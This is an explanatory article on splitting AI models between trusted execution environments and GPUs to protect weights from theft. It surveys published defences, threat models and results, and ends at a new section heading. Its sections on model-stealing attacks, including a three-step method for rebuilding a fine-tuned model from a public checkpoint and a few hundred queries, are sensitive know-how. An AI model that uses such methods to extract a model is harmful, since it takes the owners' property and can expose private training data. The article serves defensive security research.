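# Splitting an AI model between trusted and untrusted hardware to protect it from theft

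## What does it mean to split a model between trusted and untrusted hardware?

Splitting a model between trusted and untrusted hardware is a way to run a neural network on a machine that somebody else controls without giving them a working copy. Suppose a company takes a language model that anyone can download, fine-tunes it (trains it further) on its own annotated contracts, and sells the result to a bank. The bank does not want its documents to leave the building, so the model has to run on the bank's computer. If the company installs the whole model there unprotected, an administrator at the bank can copy its files and then run, alter or resell it. So the company puts most of the model on the computer's graphics processor (GPU), where the administrator can read it, and keeps the small remainder in a sealed-off area of the main processor, where the administrator should not be able to read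 it. Someone who copies only the part on the GPU should not get a working model.

The sealed-off area of the hardware is called a trusted execution environment, or TEE. The part of the model inside it is the protected core, and the rest is the exposed part.

Banks are one kind of customer for such an arrangement. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) also lists cars and robots, which cannot wait for a distant server to reply, and phones, which now have chips fast enough to run a model. Encrypting the model's file on disk does not prevent theft in any of these places, because the computer has to decrypt the weights before it can use them. *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that many models inside phone apps have no protection, and that an attacker can steal many of the protected ones by dumping the phone's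 memory while the model is running. The owner of a leaked model loses money, and the leak may also expose other people's private information, since a model can reveal facts about its training data.

### Where the work in a model lies

A language model is a stack of layers. It turns text into lists of numbers called activations, one list for each token (a word or piece of a word), and each layer turns those lists into new ones. The model's weights are numbers stored in large matrices. They hold what the model learned in training and stay fixed while it processes text.

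If x is a list of n activations and W is a weight matrix with n rows and m columns, the layer computes y = xW, which takes n × m multiplications. It then applies a non-linear function to each number in y, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero, which takes only m small operations. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs therefore requires about 16.8 million multiplications for the matrix and 4,096 operations for the non-linear function. The non-linear step is still necessary, because (xW₁)W₂ equals x(W₁W₂), so two layers without it between them would be equivalent to one.

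*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018), which describes an early system for sharing work between a TEE and a GPU, found that non-linear steps took about 1.5% of the computation in VGG16, an image classifier, on a single processor thread. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds another kind of work for transformers, the design behind current language models. In the attention step, where the model relates each token to the others, it multiplies activations by activations. This involves no weights, but the amount of computation grows with the square of the text's length.

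A GPU multiplies matrices much faster than a TEE on an ordinary processor, so the natural split is to give the GPU the matrices and keep the lighter steps in the TEE. But the matrices are also what the company most wants to keep secret. Some designs hide a few whole layers in the TEE and leave the rest exposed. Others send all the matrices to the GPU, using weight obfuscation to scramble the weights and masking to hide the activations. In these designs, the TEE may hold little more than the lighter steps and a set of keys.

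Either way, the two parts must exchange activations. Each transfer is called a crossing, and a design that keeps every non-linear step inside the trusted hardware needs several crossings per layer for every token the model produces.

### What a TEE does

A TEE is an area of a processor and its memory that the rest of the machine, including the operating system, should not be able to read or change. Intel's SGX protects a single program, which runs in what Intel calls an enclave. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and decrypts data only as it loads it. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. This is easier to work with, but the model's owner has to trust that entire operating system, whereas with SGX the owner has to trust one program and a small library beneath it. On phones the usual TEE is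 Arm's TrustZone, which divides the processor into a normal world for apps and a secure world for tasks like key storage.

The company in the example needs to verify that the TEE is real without relying on the bank's word, and it does this through attestation. The bank's processor produces a signed report on the code in the TEE, and the company checks the signature with the chip maker's public key. If the code is what the company expects, the company opens an encrypted channel that ends inside the TEE and sends the protected core through it. If someone at the bank has modified the code, the report shows the change and the company sends nothing. Attestation does not prove that the code is free of bugs or that the hardware protects the TEE as it is supposed to.

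The TEE also protects data only while the data is inside it. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) describes how data moves to the GPU from a TEE that isolates a virtual machine. The TEE copies the data from its private memory into a shared region that outside devices can access, and the data then travels over the machine's internal bus to the GPU. Whoever controls the machine can read the shared region. They can also read the GPU's memory, unless the GPU is a confidential one, which has its own protection.

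### Who might take the model

Most designers of split models have the owner of the device in mind, like the bank in the example or anyone with a phone. This attacker can read a great deal. Saini and colleagues give them the operating system, the main memory, the GPU and the link between the GPU and the TEE, along with full knowledge of the model's architecture and of the protection scheme. They lack only the secrets inside the TEE. Zhou and colleagues spell out what such a person can collect over time:

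- every block of numbers that crosses the boundary, and everything the GPU computes from it;
- a fresh disguised copy of the weights each time the TEE changes its keys;
- the identity of the public checkpoint, the published model from which the company started, which known fingerprinting techniques can reveal;
- some answers from the model itself, which the attacker can use as training examples.

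The public checkpoint gives an attacker a starting point for stealing the fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning begins from those published weights.

A company that runs its model on rented cloud servers faces a different sort of attacker. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) names cloud providers, cluster administrators and other tenants of the same hardware as possible thieves. The provider and its administrators can read stored files, ordinary memory, the shared region and an unprotected GPU. Another tenant sees much less, unless they break out of their own virtual machine. The server also receives users' prompts, which need to be kept private too. Slalom hides these inputs from the GPU and checks the GPU's answers, but it leaves the weights exposed, and Tramèr and Boneh state that it gives no model privacy against the server. Splitting work between a TEE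 and a GPU therefore doesn't necessarily protect a model from theft.

Another possible attacker is an intruder who gains access to the machines in the developer's own data centre, for example with a stolen administrator's password. The developer owns the machines and trusts its staff, so it would normally leave the weights unencrypted in GPU memory. The intruder can read whatever the stolen account can read, which might be the stored model files, the memory of the host computers or the contents of the GPUs. They cannot physically open the machines and could lose access any day, but they may not need long, since a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. Research on split models rarely addresses this attacker directly. The closest case is probably the dishonest administrator considered by Chrapek and colleagues, because an intruder with an administrator's password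 can read the same data.

The value of splitting a model depends on the TEE being secure. Saini and colleagues assume that it is, and Zhou and colleagues exclude side channels, which are leaks through timing, memory access patterns and the like. These assumptions are reasonable for studying the split by itself, but they are weakest against the attacker these papers take most seriously, the device's owner, who has unlimited time to take the machine apart. Moon and colleagues call their phone TEE "software-secure", meaning that it withstands a hostile operating system, but they do not claim that it withstands someone with physical access to the hardware.

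### From white-box to black-box

The usual goal of a split is to limit an attacker who controls the machine to black-box access, which means they can only send queries and look at the answers, like any customer of an online service. Without such protection, the attacker would have white-box access, which means they could see the model's weights and internals.

White-box access makes a model much easier to steal than black-box access does. With white-box access, the thief can simply copy the weights. With black-box access, the thief has to send inputs, record the answers, and train a surrogate model to imitate them, which usually takes tens of thousands of queries and produces a worse copy. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of theft on image classifiers in *No Privacy Left Outside*, limiting the attacker's queries to less than 1% of the number of examples used to train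 the model. For ResNet18, a common classifier, on a set of small photographs in ten classes, the white-box thief got the model's full accuracy of 95.91%. The black-box thief's surrogate reached 19.88%, where guessing would give about 10%. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the white-box thief's accuracy was on average 4.28 times the black-box thief's.

Zhang and colleagues ran the same comparison for membership inference, which means trying to tell whether a particular record was in the training data. If the records are medical, a correct answer may reveal that a named person was a patient. Models tend to be more confident about examples they have already seen, so the attacker trains a small classifier to recognize those examples from the model's confidence scores. Half of the test records were in the training data, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the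 black-box attacker did no better. White-box access to the same ResNet18 raised the attacker's accuracy to 70.37%.

Researchers have put the goal into symbols in two ways. Zhou and colleagues count the attacker as the winner if

accuracy(surrogate) ≥ accuracy(original) − δ,

where δ is a small tolerated shortfall. The attacker does not have to recover a single weight exactly. A copy that does the job is enough. Zhang and colleagues look at it from the defender's side. For them the best split is the cheapest configuration C for which

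|Security(C) − Security(black-box)| < Δ.

Here Security(C) is how well an attack succeeds against configuration C, and Δ is the extra risk the owner will accept. The black-box term stands for a TEE that holds the whole model and returns only final answers. A split can at best match that level of protection.

Black-box access therefore sets a minimum for the attacker's success, which is above zero and can rise with more queries. The 19.88% figure is for an attacker with a small query budget, but a bank that hosts the machine could keep querying it for months unless the protected core limits how often it answers. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the model returns only a label, which fits phone apps well (all 24 Android apps they checked did this). A language model returns whole paragraphs, and each answer presumably gives an imitator more information than a single label would, so the figures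 for image classifiers may well overstate how well the defence would protect a language model.

### Why not put the whole model inside?

Even if a split can at best match the protection of running the whole model in a TEE, people split models in 2018 because the whole model did not fit in the TEE and ran far too slowly there. This is still true on phones, but it is now only partly true on servers.

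The first constraint is memory. The SGX processors that Tramèr and Boneh used set aside 128 megabytes for protected memory, but VGG16 needs about 550. An enclave that exceeds its limit has to keep moving encrypted pages in and out of ordinary memory, which is slow. Intel's support page, last reviewed in June 2026, lists a limit of 256 megabytes for all Xeon server chips before the third Xeon Scalable generation. From that generation on (SGX arrived in it with the Ice Lake chips of 2021), the limit is 512 gigabytes per processor, or a terabyte on a board with two. The old design relied on a tree of checksums held partly on the chip, which limited the tree's size, and Intel replaced it with a form of encryption that does not need the tree. An Intel engineer quoted in CRN's *Intel Xeon Ice Lake CPUs To Get SGX With Expanded Security Features* said that moving data in and out of small enclaves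 had been a major cause of poor performance. Some recent chips have lower limits, including some fifth-generation models with 64 gigabytes, but that is still enough for a model with 7 billion weights, which takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes each.

TDX and SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, so in practice they can protect roughly as much memory as the server can give that machine. Chrapek and colleagues tested TDX on Intel servers with 512 gigabytes of memory and rented a confidential virtual machine with an AMD processor and 320 gigabytes.

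Papers on split models often say that a TEE is 30 or 50 times slower than a GPU. Zhang and colleagues give both numbers and cite Slalom for each. In Slalom, Tramèr and Boneh ran MobileNet, a small image classifier, at 16 images a second in an SGX enclave and 900 on an Nvidia Titan XP, a factor of 56. The enclave used one thread of a desktop processor, because using more brought little or no benefit. Much of the gap comes from comparing one processor thread with a GPU, and would exist without a TEE. The GPU also drew almost three times as much power, so the gap per unit of energy was nearer 18 or 20. The figure dates from 2018 and describes hardware that nobody would now choose for the job, but later papers still repeat it in their introductions.

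Chrapek and colleagues separated the two effects. They ran complete models from Llama 2, a family of openly published language models, inside SGX and TDX on recent Intel servers with built-in circuits for matrix arithmetic. Compared with the same processor without protection, the TEE reduced throughput by less than 10% and increased delay by less than 20%. The 7-billion-weight model produced words faster than people read. The 70-billion-weight model did not fit in the memory attached to one processor, and when spread over two, it produced words more slowly than people read. In the two-processor tests, the overhead rose to between 12% and 24% for TDX and to as much as 230% for SGX.

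So on a new enough server the TEE is no longer slow, and the bank in the example could probably run a modest model entirely inside one. But the TEE is still on a CPU, not a GPU. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) still gives this as the reason to split, and Chrapek and colleagues agree that a GPU has much higher raw speed as long as the model fits on it. Confidential GPUs address this limitation by extending the TEE to the GPU.

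Phones have gained much less. Moon and colleagues put the secure memory of a typical TrustZone phone at 10 to 32 megabytes in 2025, with no access to the phone's AI accelerator. The 14-gigabyte model above is more than 400 times the size of even the 32-megabyte figure. *FlexServe* (2026), a design for running language models in TrustZone, explains why the secure memory stays so small. TrustZone can mark only a handful of memory regions as secure (eight, for example), each region has to be one unbroken stretch, and phone makers fix the regions when the phone starts. Any memory they reserve for a large model is unavailable to ordinary apps. On the small chips in sensors and appliances, secure memory shrinks to tens of kilobytes, according to *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026). Even a split model is hard to fit there, because the secure side has to hold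 both the protected layers and the software that runs them.

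## Which parts of a model have been protected, and what do the exposed parts reveal?

When secure memory can hold only part of a model, designers have to choose which part to protect. In the systems published between 2020 and 2023, they mostly trained the whole model first, then put the layers or weights that looked sensitive in the TEE and left the rest on the GPU. Saini and colleagues now describe this as an early strategy. It failed against a thief who starts from a public checkpoint. The reason it failed matters for language models too, because some recent proposals for them go back to hiding a few layers.

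### Five rules of thumb

In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang and colleagues collected 15 papers from 2018 to 2023 that split a neural network between a TEE and other hardware. They excluded five, three of them (including Slalom) because those systems cannot stop model stealing. The other ten papers used five rules for splitting the network, and Zhang and colleagues chose one system to represent each rule.

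**Last layers.** DarkneTZ (2020) hides the layers nearest the output. In an image classifier, the early layers tend to pick out general features such as edges, and the late layers turn those features into a decision for the particular task, so the private information seems to be in the late layers. *TensorShield* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes the purpose of hiding them as protecting information about the classifier. Zhang and colleagues chose DarkneTZ because other researchers rated it the best available protection for training data.

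**First layers.** Serdab (2020) hides the layers nearest the input. Sun and colleagues say this protects the general information in a model. A thief without those layers also cannot turn a photograph into the kind of input the exposed layers expect.

**Largest weights.** A system called Magnitude hides the weights furthest from zero, wherever they are in the network, presumably because they affect the output most. Its recommended setting hides 1% of the weights. It also hides the non-linear steps.

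**Random middle layers.** SOTER (2022) hides a random 20% of the layers, presumably so that a thief cannot plan around a fixed choice. It also conceals the weights of each exposed layer by multiplying them by a secret number, and checks the GPU's results for tampering.

**Non-linear steps.** ShadowNet (2023) keeps only the non-linear steps in the TEE. These are hard to hand over to a GPU safely but contain no weights worth stealing. All the matrices go to the GPU in disguised form, so the secrecy of the weights depends entirely on the disguise.

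The choice of rule also affects how often data must cross the boundary. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares a dozen earlier systems on this point. DarkneTZ and Serdab hide one unbroken block, so they need a fixed number of crossings however deep the model is, while the number for SOTER and ShadowNet grows with the number of layers.

All five rules rest on the assumption that the exposed part gives a thief little more than the model's answers already do. Designers had some evidence for this. According to *TEESlice* (2024), in their retraining experiments, an attacker who took the exposed part and rebuilt the rest ended up with a model about as accurate as a black-box copy. But Zhang and colleagues point out that the attackers in the DarkneTZ and Magnitude experiments had no pretrained model or public data to start from, though a real thief can download both.

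### What a thief with a public checkpoint could steal

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with a better-equipped thief, who can read everything outside the TEE, can work out the model's architecture, and has a public checkpoint of the same or an equivalent design. The thief still gets only labels back and must still make fewer queries than 1% of the number of training examples. For CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small training photographs, that means fewer than 500 queries.

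The theft has three steps:

1. The thief takes the public checkpoint as a first draft of the stolen model.
2. The thief overwrites the draft with the private model's weights wherever those are exposed. For ShadowNet, the thief first uses the public checkpoint to undo the disguise.
3. The thief queries the protected model and trains the draft on the labels that come back.

The black-box thief in the comparison gets the same checkpoint and number of queries and skips only the second step, so any difference in the two thieves' results comes from the exposed weights.

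The benchmark covered five image classifiers on four datasets (CIFAR10, CIFAR100, STL10 and UTKFace, a set of face photographs). The main results are for three of the classifiers, AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16, on all four datasets, giving twelve combinations. The other two, ResNet34 and VGG19, gave broadly similar results. Zhang and colleagues set up each defence as its designers recommended, and for DarkneTZ they hid the final classification layer. They also used each stolen copy for membership inference. The last two columns of the table below are averages over the twelve combinations, with the black-box attacker's accuracy set to 1.

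| Defence | What the TEE held | Stolen copy's accuracy, ResNet18 on CIFAR10 | Stealing accuracy relative to black-box | Membership inference relative to black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 95.91% | 4.28× | 1.39× |
| ShadowNet | Non-linear steps | 91.58% | 4.28× | 1.39× |
| Serdab | First four layers | 93.94% | 4.03× | 1.34× |
| DarkneTZ | Last layer | 87.55% | 3.92× | 1.28× |
| Magnitude | Largest 1% of weights, non-linear steps | 89.92% | 3.91× | 1.25× |
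| SOTER | Random 20% of layers | 92.61% | 3.76× | 1.16× |
| Whole model in TEE | Everything | 19.88% | 1.00× | 1.00× |

None of the five defences came close to the protection of a fully hidden model. With Serdab, the thief needed fewer than 500 queries to make a copy of ResNet18 that was within two percentage points of the original on CIFAR10. In Zhang and colleagues' table, ShadowNet's average equals the figure for no protection. The twelve ShadowNet results in the table average about 3.98, so there is probably a misprint, but 3.98 would still be a poor result. Zhang and colleagues also report that the thief could recover 95% of ShadowNet's disguised weights. Obfuscation has since become a research subject of its own, and Zhou and colleagues have studied attacks on it in language models.

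Some individual results were better than the averages. On AlexNet with STL10, the thief reached 37.60% against SOTER and 35.98% against ShadowNet, compared with 76.55% against an unprotected model. The black-box thief reached only 15.26%, though, and no defence reduced stealing to the black-box level in any of the twelve combinations. SOTER came closest, on AlexNet with the face photographs, where the thief reached 58.86%, compared with 48.62% for the black-box thief.

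The defences did somewhat better against membership inference. SOTER had the lowest attack accuracy of the five in seven of the twelve combinations, and on VGG16 with CIFAR100 the attacker was right 50.10% of the time, about as good as guessing. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to SOTER hiding more layers than the others, which also makes it slower to run.

The exact ratios depend on the query limit, since more queries would help the black-box thief and narrow the gap. If anything, though, the limit makes the result worse for the defences, because it shows that a thief who already has most of the weights needs few queries.

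### Hiding more of the model

Zhang and colleagues tried putting more and more of each model in the TEE, using every rule except ShadowNet's, which has no setting to adjust. They repeated the attacks each time and looked for the smallest protected part that reduced the thief's success to the black-box level. As a measure of the slowdown, they used the share of the model's multiplications and additions that ran inside the TEE, after checking on an SGX machine that delay rises with that share.

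When AlexNet's last layers were hidden, how much of the model needed protection depended on the dataset. On STL10 and the face photographs, stealing fell to the black-box level once the TEE did 39.44% of the computation. On CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, that took 100%, so the whole model had to go inside the TEE. The owner could not have predicted this difference from the datasets.

Testing four rules on twelve combinations gave 48 cases, and in 35 of them the smallest core that stopped stealing was the entire model. On average, the smallest core that worked held 82.13% of the model's computation when the last layers were hidden, 90.60% for the largest weights, 94.88% for the first layers and 95.42% for random middle layers. Some of these figures may be slightly too high because the tested settings were far apart. For the largest weights, for example, the next setting after 90% was 100%.

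Stopping membership inference required hiding much less of the computation. Hiding the last layers was enough, and these made up 16.51% of the computation on average and only 3.01% for VGG16 with the face photographs. The recommendation to use DarkneTZ for protecting training data was therefore reasonable, although the single layer it usually hides was too little. Sun and colleagues later found the same pattern. In simple models, the final classifier holds most of the information about who was in the training data, while in more complex models the layers before it also hold a good deal.

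To use one of these rules against theft, an owner would have to attack their own model at many settings, and repeat the attacks for every new model and dataset. They might well find that they need to hide the whole model.

### Why the exposed weights give so much away

Zhang and colleagues trace the failure to the order of the steps. The owner trains the whole model on private data before dividing it, so training has already changed all the weights, including those that end up on the GPU.

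A little notation shows why this helps a thief. Let Pᵢ be the public checkpoint's weights in layer i, and Dᵢ the change that fine-tuning makes to them. The private model's layer is then

Wᵢ = Pᵢ + Dᵢ.

The thief already has every Pᵢ and can read Wᵢ for any layer the owner exposes. For a hidden layer, the thief substitutes Pᵢ, which differs from Wᵢ only by Dᵢ, and can then correct much of the resulting error with a few hundred queries. If the owner hides only the last layer, the thief starts with exact copies of all the others and a rough version of the last.

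This also explains why the earlier tests looked reassuring. A thief without a public checkpoint has to fill the hidden layers with random numbers and is missing all of Wᵢ, while a thief with a checkpoint is missing only Dᵢ.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the GPU should never hold weights trained on private data. Their system, TEESlice, divides the model before training it.

### Hiding what the thief cannot download

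Private training touches every weight, but some of the changes are probably worth much less to a thief than others. Sun and colleagues built TensorShield on this idea. They accept the usual order of training first and splitting afterwards, and they choose the protected core by comparing the private model with the public checkpoint. Their unit is the tensor, here a single block of weights within a layer, such as one convolution. They score each tensor k as

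Iₖ = [ (1/n) Σᵢ (∂L/∂wᵢ) Δwᵢ ] × [ 1 − cos(f(private), f(public)) ].

The first bracket estimates how much the tensor contributed to learning. For each of its n weights wᵢ, it multiplies the latest update Δwᵢ by that weight's effect on the training loss L, then averages the results. Dividing by n keeps large tensors from scoring highly just because of their size. The second bracket measures how far the private model has moved from the public one. The function f produces a heat map of the parts of an image that influence the decision at that tensor, and the cosine is 1 when the two models' maps have the same pattern. An important tensor that works the same way in the public checkpoint therefore scores near zero, and hiding it would waste secure memory because the thief can download an equivalent.

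In a ResNet18 that Sun and colleagues trained on CIFAR100, the first convolution processed images in much the same way as its public counterpart, while a convolution in the third group of layers had changed a lot. This may help to explain why Serdab did so badly in the benchmark, since some of what it hides was already available from the public model.

To decide how many tensors to hide, Sun and colleagues hide the highest-scoring ones, simulate a thief starting to train a copy, and measure how quickly the copy's errors fall. The first 20 rounds of training predict the outcome well enough that they don't need to run all 100. They stop adding tensors when the copy is at most one percentage point more accurate than a black-box copy. For the ResNet18 on CIFAR100, hiding about 8% of the weights was enough. Hiding the last four layers, as DarkneTZ does, covered more than 85% of the weights and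 still failed. Across four image models and four datasets, copies stolen from models protected by TensorShield were on average 1.03 times as accurate as black-box copies, and membership inference worked no better than it does against a black box.

TensorShield also masks only some activations. Those that pass from the TEE to ordinary memory can reveal whether an input was in the training data, but masking all of them is slow on a phone. Sun and colleagues therefore compare the activations for training examples with those for other examples, using a distance that runs from 0 (identical distributions) to 1. They mask activations only where the distance is above 0.1, because they found that lower values hardly affect the attack. With ResNet18 on STL10, only the last two tensors needed masking.

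Their attacker is the one from Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, with a public checkpoint, full knowledge of the defence, label-only answers and queries up to 1% of the training data, which makes the results comparable. But Sun and colleagues use a standard stealing method, Knockoff Nets, to choose which tensors to hide, and then measure the protection against the same kind of theft, so the results show only that the selection defeats the attack it was designed to defeat. A thief with ten times as many queries, or one who trained the copy differently, might find the hidden 8% easy to relearn. TensorShield may also place some of the critical tensors on the GPU in disguised form when that is faster, so part of its security depends on the disguise. Sun and colleagues tested only image models and leave language models to future work.

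### Choosing parts of a language model

Rules based on depth have a weaker rationale in language models. Nayan, Zhang and Sun (2025), in *SecureInfer*, argue that image classifiers are organised in a rough hierarchy from general to specific, whereas a language model spreads what it has learned over many layers, attention heads and even positions in the text. They therefore sort the model by type of component. Their placement table puts these parts in an SGX enclave:

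- the matrices that prepare activations for the attention step, and the attention step itself;
- the feed-forward matrices that follow attention in each layer;
- any LoRA adapters, which are small extra matrices that hold the results of fine-tuning.

The GPU gets the embedding (the table that turns tokens into numbers), the non-linear functions and simple additions. This is almost the reverse of ShadowNet, and it leaves the GPU very little to do, since the attention and feed-forward matrices account for most of a language model's weights. The paper's abstract describes a different arrangement, with the non-linear layers in the enclave and the other matrix multiplications on the GPU in encrypted form. Since the two descriptions conflict, it is hard to say what someone reading the GPU's memory would find.

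What the exposed part of SecureInfer reveals remains untested, because the attacker in its security test never reads the GPU's memory. Nayan and colleagues assume an attacker with ordinary user access, who queries the model and studies its answers. They tested a four-layer version of Llama 2 and trained a surrogate on its answers. With the defences on, the surrogate's text scored below 0.12 on BLEU, a measure of overlap in wording that runs from 0 to 1, and matched 56.4% of the original's tokens. But the defences included slight random changes to the model's answers. An attacker who sees only answers cannot tell which chip produced them, so the improvement almost certainly came from those changes and not from the split.

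### Hiding only the first few layers

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, expose more of the model to the attacker. They consider a company that supplies a closed model to a customer, such as a hospital, that must keep its data on its own machines and wants to fine-tune the model there. The customer can adapt only the exposed layers, so the company has a reason beyond speed to hide as few as possible.

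Their attacker knows the architecture of the whole model and all the exposed weights. The attacker can query the model and sees both its final answer and the activations that come out of the hidden part, which the exposed layers need as input when the hidden part comes first. To build a copy, the attacker fills the hidden layers with random weights and trains them in one of three ways:

- adjust the whole model until its answers match the original's;
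- adjust only the replaced layers until the answers match;
- adjust only the replaced layers until their activations match those from the hidden part.

The basic training set has 51,000 examples from two public collections, and Huang and colleagues also built larger sets of up to 500,000. They measure success with a ratio,

R(I) = score of the copy ÷ score of the original,

where I is the set of hidden layers. The aim is to find the smallest I for which R(I) is close to its value when every layer is hidden.

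When Huang and colleagues ran this test on the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 with the end of the model hidden, attackers recovered nearly all of its abilities in six subject areas. Other researchers have also recovered the weights of language models' final layers using only the scores the models give to possible next tokens. But when Huang and colleagues hid the first two of Llama 2's 80 layers, the protection was comparable to hiding the whole model, and customers could fine-tune it about as well as when the last two layers were hidden. An earlier paper, *Enhancing the Resilience of LLMs Against Grey-box Extractions*, reports a similar result for the 7-billion-weight version, where hiding one well-chosen early layer protected the model about as well as hiding all 32.

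Huang and colleagues support this with a theorem. They consider a model with L layers, hide the layer at position αL (so α = 0.1 is a tenth of the way up), and let L go to infinity. They prove that there is a threshold α* between 0 and 1. If the hidden layer is below the threshold and the thief trains a replacement with a randomised process, the copy's output almost surely has rank one. Each token's row of numbers is then a multiple of the same row, so the copy has lost nearly everything that distinguishes one token from another. Above the threshold, there are models for which no replacement layer causes this collapse on every input. Intuitively, an earlier mistake has more layers in which to spread.

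The theorem applies to a simplified transformer with only attention steps and infinitely many layers, so it supports the general direction but can't be used to calculate how many layers of a real model to hide. To choose that number, Huang and colleagues use what they call distillation difficulty, which is the model's average error after random weights replace the hidden layers and before any further training. They hide one layer, then two, and so on, until this error is nearly as large as with every layer hidden. The method takes little compute because it doesn't require simulating a theft. It relies on an argument that training changes the weights of a very large network only slightly, so a copy that starts with a large error will still have a large error after training.

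These results depend on the thief starting from random weights. A thief with a public checkpoint doesn't have to, and Zhang and colleagues had already shown with image models how much difference that makes. Suppose the company that fine-tuned a downloadable model on its contracts hides the first two layers. The thief can replace them with the first two layers of the published model, and the copy may work reasonably well before any training. Distillation difficulty would then greatly overstate the protection. None of the three attacks covers this case, because Huang and colleagues use published models such as Llama 2 as stand-ins for secret ones and never let the attacker use the published version of the hidden layers.

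For a developer that trained its model from scratch and has published no close relative of it, the random start is realistic, and the result is more encouraging. But 500,000 examples is little data compared with the trillions of tokens used to train a large language model, and a thief who holds 78 of 80 layers has only two to rebuild. Each query also gives this thief thousands of numbers per token to train on, from the output of the protected layers, whereas the thief in the image benchmark got a single label per query.

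## Can training confine the secret to the protected core?

In TEESlice, which Zhang and colleagues proposed after their benchmark, the owner trains only the part of the model that will run in the TEE. The exposed part is a public model that the owner never changes, and everything learned from the private data goes into small additions inside the TEE.

In the earlier notation (Wᵢ = Pᵢ + Dᵢ), TEESlice puts only the public weights Pᵢ on the GPU and keeps its equivalent of Dᵢ in the TEE. Someone who copies the GPU's weights gets only the public model, which is free to download.

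An owner could also subtract the public weights from a finished model and hide every difference Dᵢ. But ordinary fine-tuning changes nearly every weight, so the TEE would have to store and multiply as much as if it held the whole model. To fit in a small TEE, the private part has to stay small during training.

### Training the slices and pruning them

Zhang and colleagues call the fixed public model the backbone and the private additions slices. In the version for image classifiers, a slice takes the output of one backbone layer and feeds its own result into a later one. It is 18 times smaller than the layer it feeds. The owner builds the model in four steps:

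1. Attach a slice between every two backbone layers that are less than three layers apart, and give each slice an importance number α that multiplies its output.
2. Train the slices and their α values together on the private data, with a penalty for complexity as well as for wrong answers.
3. Remove every slice whose α is below a starting threshold, and retrain.
4. Measure the accuracy. If it is above 99% of what an ordinary fine-tuned model achieves, save the model, remove the slices with the smallest α, and retrain. If not, keep training. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds.

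The owner deploys the last saved model. In the experiments, producing it took about as long as training the ordinary model, which the owner also needs in order to know what accuracy to aim for. Unlike the older splits, TEESlice doesn't require the owner to simulate a theft at each setting, because the GPU holds only public weights however many slices the owner removes. Pruning therefore affects speed and accuracy but not what the exposed weights reveal.

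The slices need to reach into the middle of the network. An earlier system, eNNclave (2020), also used public weights for the exposed layers but kept only the last layer private. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on their models and datasets, accuracy fell by 34% on average.

### Hiding the activations

The weights on the GPU reveal nothing about the secret, but the activations could. Suppose a slice were a single matrix with 4,096 inputs, and an attacker could see the activations going in and coming out. Each token would give the attacker another set of equations about the matrix, and 4,096 sufficiently different tokens, only several pages of text, would be enough to solve for it. Real slices can be more complicated, but an attacker could still train a copy on the recorded inputs and outputs.

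TEESlice therefore masks the activations before they leave the TEE. It also keeps the backbone's non-linear steps in the TEE and can check the GPU's results for tampering. Its security depends on both the masks and the training method. TEESlice prepares part of the masking in advance, and Saini and colleagues have since reported vulnerabilities in language-model systems that rely on precomputed noise.

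### How well TEESlice resisted theft

Zhang and colleagues tested TEESlice against the thief from their benchmark, who this time also knew which backbone TEESlice used and how the slices were arranged. Over the twelve combinations of model and dataset, the stolen copies were on average 1.23 times as accurate as black-box copies. The ratio for the best of the older splits was 3.76.

In four combinations, the thief attacking TEESlice did worse than the black-box thief. The highest ratio was for VGG16 on CIFAR10, where the stolen copy reached 30.87%, compared with 14.62% for the black-box copy and 92.95% for the unprotected model. The exposed weights probably don't explain the difference, since they contain nothing private. The two thieves started from different network designs, which may matter more. Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of queries from 50 to 30,000 and found no statistically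 significant difference between TEESlice and black-box protection.

Membership inference did no better than guessing in any of the twelve combinations. The table gives exactly 50.00% for all of them. Measurements would normally vary a little, so these figures may partly reflect the argument that the attacker has no useful information.

With TEESlice, the TEE did 4.95% of the model's computation on average. The older rules needed 82% to 95% to stop theft, more than 16 times as much. The advantage is smaller for an owner who only wants to protect the training data, since hiding the last layers did that with just over three times TEESlice's share.

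On a desktop computer with SGX and an Nvidia GTX 1080, TEESlice processed 41 to 86 images a second. The same models processed 1.6 to 7.7 a second entirely inside the enclave and 103 to 495 on the unprotected GPU. The extended version of the paper, *TEESlice*, shows that most of the speedup over the fully enclosed model came from moving the backbone out of the enclave. Running the backbone on the ordinary processor made the system about 18 times faster, and using the GPU raised this to about 23. The enclave had only about 93 megabytes of usable memory, so the advantage would probably be smaller on newer servers with much larger enclaves.

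### What it costs in accuracy

The extended version adds two larger image classifiers, for a total of 20 combinations. The average stealing ratio was 1.32, and the TEE's share of the computation was 3.44%. The larger models also give a better idea of how much the method reduces accuracy.

Both papers give an average accuracy loss of 0.34% relative to the ordinary fine-tuned model. This leaves out AlexNet, which mostly improved because the backbone, ResNet18, is a better network. But the average combines gains on some datasets with clear losses on others:

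| Original model | Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | TEESlice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | CIFAR100 | 79.94% | 76.79% |
| ResNet34 | CIFAR100 | 81.00% | 76.53% |
| ResNet34 | Face photographs | 87.69% | 89.55% |
| VGG19 | CIFAR100 | 71.38% | 73.15% |

The two losses on CIFAR100 are much larger than the 1% that the pruning step should allow. Small slices may not be able to adapt a fixed backbone well enough to tell all 100 classes apart. ResNet34 is also larger than the backbone that replaced it. An owner would have to check the accuracy on their own task, because the average doesn't predict it.

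### Private adapters for language models

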